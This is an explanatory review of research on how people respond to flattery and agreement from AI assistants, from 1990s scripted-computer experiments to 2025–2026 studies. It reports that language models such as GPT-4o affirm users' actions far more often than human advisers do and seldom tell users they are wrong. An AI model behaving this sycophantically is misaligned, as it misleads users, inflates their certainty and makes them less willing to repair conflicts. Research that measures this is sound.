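# How People Respond to Flattery and Agreement from AI Assistants

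## What flattery and agreement mean and how responses to them are measured

AI assistants such as ChatGPT run on large language models, programs that have learned from vast amounts of text how to continue a conversation. People consult them about facts, their writing and, increasingly, their own lives, and many assistants readily praise users and take their side. In the 1990s, psychologists began to study how people respond to praise from ordinary computers. In 2025 and 2026, researchers took up the question again with conversational AI, asking whether people like and trust an agreeable assistant more, and whether they judge their own opinions and conduct differently afterwards.

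Suppose a user tells an assistant that they shouted at their flatmate for leaving dirty dishes in the sink again, and asks whether to apologise. The assistant could answer, "You are an unusually considerate person," which praises the user but leaves the question open. It could answer, "Your flatmate was in the wrong and you owe no apology," which takes the user's side without praising them. It could do both. Or it could say, "It makes sense that you were angry," and then recommend an apology.

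*Flattery* is praise of the user that does not depend on how good the user's work, idea or conduct is. If a user describes a quarrel and the assistant calls them considerate, that is flattery if it would say the same to anyone who wrote in about a quarrel, and sincere praise if something in the user's account earned it. *Agreement* means taking the user's side on a question of fact, opinion or conduct, with or without praise. *Validation* means telling users that their feelings, reasoning or actions are reasonable. Telling the user that their anger was reasonable leaves open who was right, but saying the same about their shouting comes close to agreement. *Sycophancy* is an assistant's tendency to praise, agree with or validate users more than is justified.

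In everyday English, calling someone sycophantic also accuses them of a motive. Most of the dictionary entries in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) describe insincere or self-seeking praise of powerful people. Du, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Without Understanding*, point out that an assistant has no career to advance or patron to please, and that its agreeableness comes from its training. The word therefore describes an assistant's replies without implying anything about its intentions.

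### Deciding what the merits warrant

Sycophantic and genuine agreement are easy to tell apart in arithmetic. In an example from *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025), a user believes that 18 − 12 = 5. A model that repeats this answer shows sycophantic agreement, but it would be genuine agreement if the user had said 6. If the model adds "You are fantastic", that is sycophantic praise whichever number the user gave.

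*Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) measures how far the praise in a reply exceeds what the user's work warrants. It scores the amount of praise, P, and estimates the warranted amount, W, from the quality of the user's contribution minus the quality expected from that user. W levels off, so even a brilliant contribution does not warrant unlimited praise. Excess praise is then max(0, P − W). "Great job" is warranted for a five-year-old who solves a simple sum but excessive for an engineer who does the same, because only the child has exceeded expectations. The method makes the judgement explicit, but people still have to make it. When two schoolteachers, each with more than thirty years in the classroom, labelled replies as excessive or not, they agreed only moderately, scoring 0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

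Replies about a quarrel can't be checked against an answer key. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the sociological idea of *face*, the favourable self-image that a person tries to keep up in company. A reply can protect the user's face by affirming them, or by avoiding correction and direct advice. One case comes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The poster had left bags of rubbish on a tree branch in a park without bins. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, found no fault and called the poster's intention to clean up "commendable", which is both agreement and praise. The human answer blamed the poster. This comparison uses a crowd's opinion as the standard, including any biases the crowd has.

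*Social sycophancy* means affirming the user's actions, perspective or self-image, even when no factual claim is involved. It can even require contradicting the user. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes "I think I did something wrong" and gets the reply "You did what's right for you". The reply contradicts the user's statement but is probably what the user hoped to hear.

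These behaviours are defined separately, and assistants that score the same on one can differ on another. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one model four sets of instructions: an objective version, told to put accuracy before agreement; a default assistant with no such instruction; and a mildly and a strongly sycophantic version. Both sycophantic versions validated users in about 94% of replies. But when the researchers presented the same conflict from each party's point of view, the strong version cleared both parties of blame in 63% of cases and the mild one in 41%.

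*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) sets three conditions for sycophancy: the user reveals a belief, preference or self-image; the reply moves towards it; and that move weakens independent judgement or needed correction. An assistant that comforts the angry flatmate but still recommends the apology is not sycophantic, however warm its tone, because it does not meet the third condition.

### Why a computer's praise might matter

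Older research gives a reason to expect that praise from a machine will affect people. In the 1990s Clifford Nass and colleagues proposed that people apply to computers the social rules they use with other people, a claim known as *computers are social actors*, or CASA. In *The Media Equation* (1996), Reeves and Nass argued more broadly that people treat media much as they treat real people and places, which they called the *media equation*. Their main example is politeness. People rated a computer more highly when that computer itself asked for the evaluation than when a different computer asked. *Machines and Mindlessness* (Nass and Moon, 2000) described such behaviour as "mindless", meaning that people apply the rules automatically, without first deciding that a computer deserves them. Participants typically denied that it did. Reeves and Nass allowed that people can override the response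 by thinking about it, but only with effort, and less readily when they are tired or busy with something else. A 1997 experiment applied this reasoning to computers that flatter.

If people respond to flattery automatically, asking them whether it works on them is a poor test. Researchers have to randomly assign people to receive different replies and compare the groups, as most of the experiments on AI assistants do.

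CASA is more a starting point than a finished theory. Lombard and Xu (2021), in *Social Responses to Media Technologies in the 21st Century*, object that it lacks explicit propositions that researchers could test and refine. They also propose that people can treat a device as humanlike knowingly, or "mindfully", as well as mindlessly. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) adds that the classic experiments mostly used single sessions with computers that followed fixed rules, whereas today's assistants can adapt to their users over time. CASA gives reason to expect that people will warm to a flattering assistant, but it doesn't predict how much or whether they will also change their minds.

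### The responses that studies measure

Researchers mostly use survey questions, usually answered on five- or seven-point scales. The questions are about either the assistant or the user.

| Response | How studies typically measure it |
|---|---|
| Liking and enjoyment | Ratings of satisfaction, respectfulness or pleasure in the conversation |
| Rated quality | A rating of how good the reply or advice was |
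| Trust in competence | Whether the assistant seems dependable, capable, consistent, meticulous |
| Trust in integrity | Whether it seems truthful, genuine, considerate, moral |
| Wish to return | Likelihood of using it again for similar questions |
| Certainty | Confidence in an opinion, or in having been in the right |
| Attitude extremity | Distance of an opinion from the middle of the scale |
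| Willingness to reconsider or apologise | Agreement with statements such as "I should apologize for what happened" |

The wording of the trust and apology items comes from an earlier version of the Cheng study under the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025). The study measures willingness to repair a quarrel by averaging agreement with three statements: that one should apologise, do something to make things better, and change something about oneself. All three measure intentions, so someone who strongly agrees may still not act.

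*Attitude extremity* is how far a person's rating is from the neutral point of a scale. On a seven-point scale, where the middle is 4, a user who moves from 5 to 6 has become more extreme, while a user who moves from 5 to 3 has changed sides but is exactly as extreme as before. A study can therefore reach different conclusions depending on whether it measures extremity or any change in opinion. In the discussions of policy topics that Naveed and Fain ran, people changed their rating about as often with the default assistant (38%) as with the objective one (36%), but movement away from the neutral point was more common with the default assistant (28% against 19%).

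A user may like an assistant without being changed by it. Someone who is already certain they are right can enjoy the assistant's agreement and leave with the same opinion. The 200 people in the Naveed and Fain discussions rated the strongly sycophantic version higher for respect than the objective one (4.47 against 3.66 out of 5), but the four versions did not differ detectably in how often people changed their opinions.

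A reply can also influence people who trust it less. Cheng and colleagues showed participants the same replies but told some that a person had written them and others that an AI had. People trusted the replies less and rated their quality lower when they believed an AI had written them. But Cheng and colleagues found no sign that the label reduced the effect of an agreeing reply on how strongly people believed they were in the right. One possible reason is that the agreeing replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, and readers can miss that omission even if they think poorly of the adviser. Low trust is therefore weak evidence that a user is safe from influence, and high ratings are weak evidence of harm.

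### What the agreeing assistant is compared with

Every effect in this field is a difference between two groups, so each result depends as much on the *comparison condition* as on the flattering or agreeing assistant. The comparison may be a neutral, challenging or default assistant, or no conversation at all.

In an invented experiment, four groups of people who have had a quarrel like the flatmates' rate how sure they are that they were in the right, from 1 to 7. The average is 5.4 for those who talked to an agreeing assistant, 4.4 for those whose assistant challenged them by arguing the flatmate's case, 5.2 for those whose assistant neutrally laid out both sides, and 5.4 for those who talked to nobody. The agreeing assistant looks harmful compared with the challenging one, because its users are a full point surer of themselves, but harmless compared with no conversation, because the averages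 are equal. In this example, the one-point gap arises because the challenging assistant made people less sure, while the agreeing one left their certainty unchanged.

Both comparisons are valid, but they answer different questions. The challenging condition is the relevant comparison for users who would otherwise have gone to a blunt friend, and the empty condition for those who would otherwise have brooded alone. A conversation also gives people time to go over the quarrel, so any difference from the empty condition mixes the effect of agreement with the effect of having talked at all. The empty condition also can't provide comparison ratings of trust or quality, because its participants have no assistant to rate.

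Published experiments differ in what they compare an agreeing assistant with. In their study's live conversations, Cheng and colleagues instructed one assistant to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The difference between the two therefore combines the effects of approval and disapproval. The researchers acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, and report that readers often took replies meant to be neutral as tacit approval. To isolate the effect of approval, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, compared an agreeing assistant with one that offered several perspectives without taking a side, and kept the instructions on tone the same. In their longest study, they added an assistant that challenged the user and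 a group with no AI.

The default assistant that Naveed and Fain used as a baseline already tended to agree with users. In three sets of test questions with two possible answers each, it sided with the user's stated view between 72% and 80% of the time, where 50% would be neutral. Participants rated the objective version below all the others for respect and satisfaction, which suggests that people prefer sycophancy. The same participants did not rate either sycophantic version significantly above the default, which suggests that extra sycophancy adds no benefit. Naveed and Fain caution that their instructions changed the assistant's tone as well as how much it agreed, so some of the objective version's poor ratings may be a reaction to its tone.

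### Reading the size of an effect

The simplest measure of an effect is the difference between two averages, in points on the scale people used. In the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, users of the agreeing assistant rated their satisfaction with their real-life social contacts at an average of 5.51 out of 7, and users of the neutral one at 5.70. The difference is 0.19 points.

Whether a fifth of a step is a lot depends on how widely people's answers vary. *Cohen's d* therefore divides the difference between the two averages by the standard deviation, a measure of the typical spread of individual answers. In this case d was 0.20, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.95 points. By convention, 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. If the answers follow a bell curve, a d of 0.20 means that a randomly chosen user of the neutral assistant would be more satisfied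 than a randomly chosen user from the other group about 56 times in 100, where 50 would mean no effect. Because d has no units, it can also be used to compare a study that used five-point scales with one that used seven-point scales.

Percentage changes in ratings need more care because they depend on where the scale starts. In the live conversations studied by Cheng and colleagues, users of the agreeing assistant rated themselves about one point further "in the right" on a 1 to 7 scale than users of the disapproving one. Cheng and colleagues also express this difference as a 25% increase. If the same seven answers had been numbered 0 to 6, the same one-point difference would have been an increase of about a third.

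A *confidence interval* shows how precisely a study has estimated a difference. The 95% interval for that one-point difference runs from 0.81 to 1.26. If researchers repeated the experiment many times and computed an interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true difference. This interval is well above zero, so chance is a poor explanation for the result.

An interval that includes zero does not prove that there is no effect, but it does show the range of effects that remain plausible. When Naveed and Fain had people revise emails with an assistant's feedback, the final quality under the strongly sycophantic version differed from the default by 0.04 points on a scale from 0 to 5, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.19. A difference of even a quarter of a point is therefore unlikely. Their result on confidence is much less precise. The odds that a user's confidence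 would fall were about five times as high with the objective assistant as with the default one, but the interval runs from roughly 2 to 14, so the data are consistent with either a doubling of the odds or a tenfold rise.

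## Experiments with scripted computers that praise their users

The early experiments on machine flattery used computers that displayed prewritten compliments at scripted points and could not judge anything their users did. B. J. Fogg and Clifford Nass published the best-known of these experiments in 1997. It is the main source for the claim that people respond positively to a computer's praise even when they know it is empty.

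### The prediction from flattery between people

Fogg and Nass took their prediction from research on *ingratiation*, the psychologists' term for efforts to make oneself liked. Reeves and Nass describe how Nass's group designed such studies. The group took a finding about how people treat one another and replaced one of the people with a computer. The rule that people like those who flatter them became the prediction that people will like computers that flatter them. The group then changed the original experiment in the same way, for instance by replacing a human tutor who praised students with a computer tutor.

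The computer experiments drew on research into flattery between people, which Miura and Nittono summarise in *Effects of a computer's messages on the user's feeling and action selection*. Flattery improves people's mood, even when they know the compliment is wrong. It also raises their self-esteem and makes them like the flatterer and rate the flatterer's work more highly. The gain in liking disappears when the flatterer is too plainly trying to be liked, although *Scientific American* reports that even obviously manipulative compliments can work.

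Psychologists have also found that targets of flattery judge the flatterer more kindly than onlookers do. Only the target has a reason to hope the praise is true. Onlookers may also think less of the target. Rogers, Sezer and Klein (2024) argue in *Too Naïve to Lead* that leaders who visibly reward flatterers risk looking naive. Onlookers are wary partly because flattery between people usually serves the flatterer, which Du and colleagues treat as part of its definition. A computer with a fixed script has nothing to gain, so its users have one less reason to discount its praise.

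### The animal-guessing experiment

In *Silicon sycophants*, Fogg and Nass (1997) had 41 people work with a computer on a cooperative task. Miura and Nittono, who later reused the task, describe it as a guessing game. The player thought of an animal and answered the computer's yes-or-no questions, and the computer then guessed the animal. The player thought of a new animal if the guess was right, and otherwise typed in a question to improve the computer's future guesses. For example, if the computer guessed a dog when the animal was a seal, the player might have typed, "Does it live in the sea?"

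Two groups saw positive messages about the questions they had typed. The experimenters told the *sincere praise* group that these messages had a basis, and told the *flattery* group that they had none, so the computer would have praised any question. Fogg and Nass say the third group received generic feedback, while Miura and Nittono say it received no message.

Afterwards the players rated their mood, their own performance, the interaction and the computer. Miura and Nittono reused about 15 of the 1997 questions in their own, longer questionnaire. These questions covered how capable and important players had felt during the task, how satisfied they were with their performance, and whether the computer was insightful, intelligent and useful.

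Flattered players reported feeling better than the generic-feedback group did, and they rated their own performance, the interaction, and the computer more highly. The sincere-praise group responded in much the same way as the flattery group. Fogg and Nass concluded that flattery from a computer can have the same general effects as flattery from a person.

All of these results come from users' self-reports. In a companion paper, *How Users Reciprocate to Computers*, Fogg and Nass (1997) list the flattery study among those that had shown differences in attitude, and add that no such research had yet clearly changed users' behavior.

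The comparison with human flattery also needs care, because no person flattered the players. Fogg and Nass compared their results with the published literature. Aharoni and Fridlund (2007) observe that many studies of this type lacked a human comparison, and they included one in their own experiment, a mock job interview with either a person or a supposedly intelligent computer. Johnson and Gardner (2007), in *The media equation and team formation*, explain that to measure how alike responses to people and computers are, researchers must change only what participants believe about their partner. Studies that did so mostly found that people respond to computers as they do to people, but less strongly. In one, people rated a joking partner as equally funny and likeable whether they believed it was a person or a computer, but they laughed more and made more sociable comments when they believed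 it was a person. Cheng and colleagues took the same approach when they tested replies labelled as human or AI.

### What 41 participants can establish

If the three groups were equal in size, each had about 14 people. With groups that small, two averages must differ by at least three-quarters of a standard deviation, close to a conventionally large effect, to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. If the true effect of flattery were medium-sized (Cohen's d of 0.5), an experiment of this size would detect it only about one time in four. When it did, it would exaggerate the effect, because only overestimates would be large enough to be significant. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that praise had some effect on these players, but a poor guide to the size of that effect.

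The more famous claim, that it made no difference whether players knew the praise was baseless, is weaker still because it depends on not finding a difference. Even if the sincere-praise and flattery groups had given identical average ratings, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between them would have extended about three-quarters of a standard deviation in each direction. Sincere praise could have worked a good deal better than flattery, and 41 people would have been too few to show it.

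People have nevertheless long treated the result as settled fact. For example, Bosker (2013) opens the interview *Clifford Nass on ‘Seductive’ Tech* by asking why flattery affects people even when they know the machine is producing it at random.

The companion study did measure behaviour, but it tested favours rather than praise. Its 76 participants searched for information on a computer and then had the chance to help a computer by comparing colours on its screen. Among those who had received useful information, people who stayed at the same computer completed an average of 11.0 comparisons, while people who moved to an identical one completed 5.9. Fogg and Nass interpreted this as reciprocity towards the helpful computer. But they report a t statistic of 14.60, which for two groups of 19 implies that the averages were more than four and a half standard deviations apart. An error in the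 printed statistics seems likelier than an effect that large, so the study is weak evidence that a computer's social behaviour changes what people do.

### Mindlessness and its rivals

Nass and his colleagues attributed results like these to mindlessness, the automatic use of social rules. Johnson and Gardner list three features of a computer that are supposed to trigger it: the computer communicates in words, its responses depend on what the user did earlier, and it fills a role that people used to fill. The computer in the guessing game had all three. On this account, a player who reads "good question" starts to respond as they would to a compliment, and remembers too late, or not at all, that the message is random.

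A simpler possibility is that praise puts people in a good mood, and people in a good mood rate everything more generously. This would explain all four of Fogg and Nass's 1997 results without any social response to the computer. Those results can't rule it out, because mood rose along with everything else. In some later experiments, mood improved but liking did not, which suggests that a better mood does not by itself make people fond of the computer.

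Players may also have wanted to believe the praise, as human targets of flattery seem to. The experimenters told the flattery group that the messages had no basis, but people can be told this without fully believing it. Miura and Nittono told all their players that the feedback was random, then asked them at the end how far it had reflected their performance. The average answer was 4.92 out of 10. The question was an imprecise measure, since even players who had seen no messages averaged 4.60, but if everyone had believed the feedback was random, the answers should have been near the bottom of the scale. A good test would have onlookers rate the computer after watching it flatter someone else. If only the target liked it more, the wish to believe would be the better explanation.

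Some people say that in such experiments they would be responding to the programmer. Reeves and Nass reject this based on their politeness studies. No participant reported thinking of the programmer, and those who had used two computers assumed that one person had programmed both, yet they were more polite to one machine than to the other. Johnson and Gardner add that in experiments by Sundar and Nass, people behaved differently when they believed they were dealing with a programmer through the computer. This is good evidence about politeness but weaker evidence about flattery, because the guessing game involved a single computer and somebody must have written the compliments. A player could reasonably have felt friendly towards that person.

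Players may also have worked out what the experimenters wanted and obliged them. Reeves and Nass again answer from the politeness studies, in which nobody guessed that manners were the subject. But the experimenters had drawn the flattery group's attention to the feedback by announcing that it was baseless. When Miura and Nittono asked players how far they had seen through the cover story, those who had received praise averaged 4.00 out of 10, against 2.30 for those who had received no messages. Both averages are low and the difference falls just short of significance, but suspicion was highest in the group where it could distort the results most.

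Nass's group also dismissed *anthropomorphism*, the belief that the computer is in some way human. Their participants were mostly educated, experienced users who firmly denied that they would ever treat a computer socially. *Anthropomorphism of computers* argues that their denials rule out only a sincere, conscious belief, and that people might also see a computer as human without thinking about it. Reeves and Nass set aside what participants said about their own politeness, because they held that people cannot observe such responses in themselves, yet they accepted the same participants' word that they had not been thinking of a programmer.

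Fogg later wrote in *Persuasive Technology* that no study had shown exactly how computers trigger social responses. Research since then has not settled the question. A summary from the University of Florida's *The Psychological Mechanisms Behind Users’ Social Response to Emerging Technologies* describes the findings on mindful and mindless responses as mixed.

### Trivia games and the cost of praise

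Eun-Ju Lee, a communication researcher at Seoul National University, ran several experiments to find out when computer flattery works. In *Flattery may get computers somewhere, sometimes* (2008), Lee had men and women play a trivia game with a computer that they knew might give wrong answers. Some players received only factual feedback, while others also received praise for their performance. Lee also varied whether the computer communicated through text with a cartoon character or through synthetic speech, and whether it had a male or female identity. On some questions, the computer suggested that the player's answer was wrong and asked again, so that Lee could count how often players accepted the suggestion.

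As in 1997, flattery improved people's overall impression of the computer and their rating of its performance. But it did so only among women, and only when the computer used text and a cartoon. Lee suggests that synthetic speech may suppress social responses, which is hard to reconcile with a theory that treats a voice as one more human cue. With this many combinations of voice, gender and user, some differences between subgroups will appear by chance, so the results, especially the restriction to women, need to be replicated before anyone relies on them.

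But flattered players were more suspicious of the computer's feedback and followed its suggestions less often. So the same remarks could improve a player's opinion of the computer while weakening its influence on the player's answers. Fogg and Nass could not have seen this, because their players had no advice to accept or refuse.

*What Triggers Social Responses to Flattering Computers* (Lee, 2010) reports two more experiments, which examined the reasons for the suspicion. In one, players who rely less on analytical thinking were less likely to accept the computer's suggestions when it flattered them, but more analytical players were not. In the other, players found the flattering computer more socially attractive than one that gave generic comments, but they doubted its claims more and dismissed its answers more often. The doubt and the dismissals disappeared when players had to do a second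 task at the same time.

This last result is the most direct test of mindlessness in the flattery research, and it supports a modified version of the idea. Doubting a flatterer seems to take attention that busy people have little of. Yet players with only one task, who had enough attention to become suspicious, still liked the flattering computer better, so their liking can't have depended on failing to notice a reason for suspicion. The finding about analytical thinkers is less consistent with this explanation, because one would expect them to be more suspicious.

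*The more humanlike, the better* (2010) reports a trivia experiment in which flattery had no stronger effect in a recorded human voice than in synthetic speech. A stronger effect would be expected if people respond to flattery because the computer seems human. The human voice itself received better ratings and more compliance, but only from people who were less analytical or more intuitive.

Miura and Nittono also ran a trivia experiment, using only text, with 72 students. Their computer praised players with messages such as "well done, few people get this one right", and even when they answered wrongly, it said the mistake was surprising. Players liked the praising computer and a silent one that gave no messages equally, at 4.03 out of 7. The praising computer scored lower than the silent one on a separate scale of traits such as responsibility and prudence (3.52 against 4.11). Players took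 an average of 1.21 of its seven suggestions, against 2.08 from the silent computer. That difference was not significant, but it was in the same direction as Lee's. Some players wrote that they found the praise hard to believe or annoying, and Miura and Nittono suspect that they read it as sarcasm.

### The guessing game again

Daniel Johnson, John Gardner and Janet Wiles used the animal game again in 2004 to test whether experience with computers affects how people respond to flattery. According to Johnson and Gardner's later summary, experienced users tended to believe that what the computer told them was true, felt better after flattery and rated the computer's performance more highly. Less experienced users did not respond in this way. Most people in an informal survey had expected experienced users to be harder to flatter, because they know better than others that a computer is a machine.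 Miura and Nittono report that flattery did not change how much even the experienced users liked the computer.

Johnson and Gardner explain this by arguing that people pay less attention to things they have done many times, and so are more likely to respond automatically. They add that there is very little evidence for this link so far. Experienced users also tended to believe the computer, so another possible explanation is that its praise pleased them because they thought it was true.

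In Johnson and Gardner's follow-up, sixty students worked alone, in a team of people, or in a team that included a computer. Experienced users with a computer teammate rated its information lower and moved their answers away from its answers. Johnson and Gardner count this as a social response too, because people sometimes judge a disappointing member of their own group more harshly than an outsider. That may be right, but if both warmth and coldness towards a computer support the theory, few results could count against it.

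In their second experiment, Miura and Nittono used the 1997 game with shorter messages that were less likely to sound sarcastic. Sixty students took part, but the analysis excluded ten who gave extreme answers. The experimenters said they were testing an artificial intelligence that was still learning, and told everyone that its feedback was random. One group then received mostly praise, another mostly criticism, and a third no messages.

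Players who received praise were calmer afterwards than those who received nothing, scoring 8.59 against 7.25 on a scale from 3 to 12. They did not like the computer any better (4.61 against 4.58 out of 7), and they rated its performance lower (3.43 against 4.31 out of 10), though this could easily be chance. With about 17 people per group, the experiment could have missed a difference in liking of up to half a point. The computer also played badly, averaging half a correct guess in twelve rounds, and people may not value praise from such a poor partner.

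Criticism had a clearer effect on liking, which fell to 3.69. The praising computer was much more popular than the critical one but no more popular than the silent one. Someone who compared only the praising and critical computers would have concluded that flattery makes people like a computer. Criticism did not drive players away, however. When the computer asked at the end for help entering data about more animals, the criticised players offered to do slightly more than the others, although the differences were not significant.

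Criticism may have advantages over praise. In *Criticism or Praise*, Bracken, Jeffres and Neuendorf (2004) found that people who received criticism as text reported more motivation and a higher opinion of their own ability, remembered more, and saw the computer as more intelligent. Research on criticism between people likewise finds that critics are less popular than those who praise but seem cleverer. *The Man Who Lied to His Laptop* suggests that people remember more after criticism because a negative remark puts them on alert, so they take in more of what comes next.

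### Replications of the wider theory

Recent attempts to replicate CASA effects have mostly concerned politeness. Reeves and Nass describe the first version of the politeness experiment. Twenty-two people learned twenty facts from a computer with a black-and-white screen and took a test, after which the computer displayed a message that it had done a great job. Half of them then rated the computer on that same computer, and the other half rated it on another machine across the room. Those who stayed at the first computer gave it better ratings on 20 of 22 adjectives.

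Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, ran a direct replication of the original study and found no such effect. Heyselaar argues that desktop computers have become ordinary, and that people may treat a technology socially only while it is new. A single failed replication can't show whether the effect faded or never existed, and the early experiments were small enough that it may never have existed. Johnson, Gardner and Wiles also found the strongest response to flattery among the people who knew computers best, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that familiarity weakens the effect.

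Other studies also found little evidence that people treat machines as they treat humans. Nass, Moon and Carney (1999), in *Are People Polite to Computers*, studied politeness in computer-based interviews. Leichtmann and Nitsch (2020), in *Is the Social Desirability Effect in Human–Robot Interaction overestimated*, tested the same idea with robots, and their data did not support it. Chiasson (2004) tested praise from computers on children and found little evidence of media equation effects. In *One size fits all*, a 2026 study that used a test of consideration for others, people were less considerate toward robots than toward humans.

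Chatbots may be different. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* accepts Heyselaar's result for desktop computers but predicts that CASA still holds for chatbots, because they are still emerging and give stronger social cues. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* (2026), a near-replication of an earlier chatbot study, provides a little support for this. Messages in a human conversational style again increased people's sense of a social presence, though the effects were generally smaller than in the original.

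A failure to replicate the finding that people are polite to computers weakens the mindlessness explanation more than the flattery effect. Being polite to a computer makes sense only if people treat it as having feelings they could hurt. They can enjoy its praise without treating it that way, because a compliment can lift their mood or confirm what they hoped was true, whatever its source.

Nobody appears to have repeated the flattery experiment as directly as Heyselaar repeated the politeness study. The two closest attempts, by Johnson, Gardner and Wiles and by Miura and Nittono, reused the animal game. Both found that flattery made at least some players feel better, but neither found that it made them like the computer more.

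## Experiments on advice about personal conflicts

The scripted computers praised people for how they played a game. Today's assistants also comment on users' private lives, where taking a user's side could affect how the user treats a friend or relative. Cheng and colleagues tested this in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States, published in *Science* in March 2026. They first audited eleven language models to find out how often assistants side with the user.

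### How often assistants side with the user

The audit ran from March to August 2025 and included GPT-4o and GPT-5 from OpenAI, a Claude model from Anthropic, a Gemini model from Google and seven models that anyone can download. Cheng and colleagues gave the models 3,027 general requests for advice, 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature. They counted how often the replies endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

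Their headline result is that the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* and The Star's *Seeking a sounding board beware the eager to please chatbot* (2026) both repeat the figure as a percentage, but it is a gap in percentage points. On the general requests, human advisers endorsed the user in 39% of the replies that took a clear position. The models did so in 77% to 94%, with an average of 87%. The gap is 48 points, and the models endorsed users more than twice as often as the humans did. Taken literally, "49% more often" would put the models' rate at about 58%. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* correctly reports the chart as showing individual models 38 to 55 percentage points above the human level.

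The figure of 49 appears to combine this gap with a 51-point gap on the Reddit posts, where the models cleared the poster in 51% of cases and humans in 0%. The human figure is zero by design, because Cheng and colleagues kept only posts whose writers the forum had blamed. The result therefore measures how often models disagree with the forum when it condemns someone, not how models and people compare across quarrels in general.

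Figures for replies that "took a clear position" leave out most of the replies to the general requests. Cheng and colleagues set aside 57% to 86% of each model's replies, and 68% of the human ones, because they were neutral or endorsed the user only implicitly. Trained annotators could not reliably tell these two categories apart. Across all replies, GPT-4o explicitly endorsed the user in 19% of cases and the human advisers in 12%, while two of the smaller models did so at about the human rate or below it. The difference in disapproval was larger. Humans explicitly disapproved in 19% of their replies, and the eleven models in only 2% to 7%. In an announcement from Stanford (2026), lead author Myra Cheng likewise said that, by default, AI advice does not tell people they are wrong.

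Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University questioned whether strangers on Reddit are the right people to compare an assistant with in a letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*. In a passage that Simanaitis quotes in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (2026), Meng argues that highly rated comments and expert replies may not capture how people respond to one another in real life, where they also flatter each other. Friends have reasons to be tactful that Reddit commenters lack, because they will see each other again.

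In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues concede that no single human baseline is ideal, because people use the same assistant as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. They chose people with no stake in the conflict as their baseline because users often expect an outside opinion, and they got similar results when they used the judgements of paid online workers instead. They leave open whether friends would side with the user more or less often than strangers. The audit is therefore good evidence that these models seldom criticised their users, but weaker evidence that they were less critical than the people those users would otherwise have asked.

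### Imagined conflicts

In the first experiment, 804 participants each read one of four family disputes from Reddit and imagined being the narrator. One narrator had told relatives at Christmas that his wife was six weeks pregnant, in the home of his brother, whose wife had miscarried three weeks earlier. In another dispute, a mother had berated her sister for asking the mother's 16-year-old daughter to cook dinner. In all four cases, the top Reddit comment blamed the narrator, while GPT-4o had judged the narrator not to be at fault.

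Participants then read one reply. The agreeing reply was GPT-4o's original answer. For the disapproving reply, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite that answer to follow the arguments of the Reddit comment. Each reply also came in a machine-like version and a friendly version, which had openings such as "Hey there". With these four groups, the researchers could separate the effect of agreement from the effect of warmth.

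The agreeing reply tells the expectant father that he is not in the wrong, that sharing such news is natural and that he was thoughtful about his sister-in-law's loss. Because this reply combines agreement, validation and praise, the experiment can't show which of them mattered. Few people would call the machine-like disapproving reply neutral, since it says his actions were "poorly thought out" and that such insensitivity probably explains why his sister-in-law isn't close to the family.

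People who read the agreeing reply rated themselves about two points more "in the right" on the 1-to-7 scale than people who read the disapproving one. They were also about 1.4 points less willing to repair the relationship. Whether the reply sounded warm or mechanical made no detectable difference to either result.

Tone did affect what people thought of the adviser. When the replies were machine-like, agreement raised trust in the adviser's integrity by 0.61 points and the wish to use it again by 0.83. When they were friendly, the estimates in the earlier version of the study were −0.02 and 0.26. The friendly tone made the disapproving reply seem more trustworthy, which removed the agreeing reply's advantage. These estimates are imprecise, and in the published article only the result for integrity remains statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. But they suggest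 that part of the apparent preference for agreement is a dislike of cold criticism.

Meng also warns in the letter that less sycophantic assistants might seem less empathetic and so be less appealing. In reply, Cheng and colleagues cite the tone experiment, in which a warm style did not account for the effects on judgement. This answers only part of the concern. The friendly disapproving replies were affectionate, but the researchers did not vary whether a reply validated the narrator's feelings separately from whether it approved of the narrator's actions.

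Participants also wrote a message to the other person in the dispute. Cheng and colleagues found that 75% of those who had read a disapproving response apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an agreeing one. This is the closest the experiments come to measuring behaviour, since writing an apology takes more effort than ticking a box. Michigan Public's *Sycophantic AI flatters and suggests you are not to blame* (2026) describes the messages as part of the chats about real conflicts, but the researchers' description of their methods includes the task only for imagined conflicts. The writers were therefore probably playing a character, and nobody received the messages. The instructions also asked them to explain why they were in the right or in the wrong, which made it easy to repeat the verdict they had just read. The 25-point difference shows that the verdict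 influenced what people wrote, but not that a quarter of users would withhold an apology they would otherwise have made.

### The same reply from a person or from an AI

The second experiment used the same four disputes and the machine-like replies. Some of its 801 participants were told that another person had written the reply and the others that an AI had, although GPT-4o wrote every reply. Johnson and Gardner asked for this kind of comparison in research on the media equation.

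When participants thought a person had written the reply, they rated its quality 0.64 points higher, trusted the adviser's competence 0.56 points more, and were 0.67 points more inclined to come back. Their trust in the adviser's integrity rose by 1.09 points on a scale from 0 to 7, more than the 0.68 points an adviser gained by agreeing.

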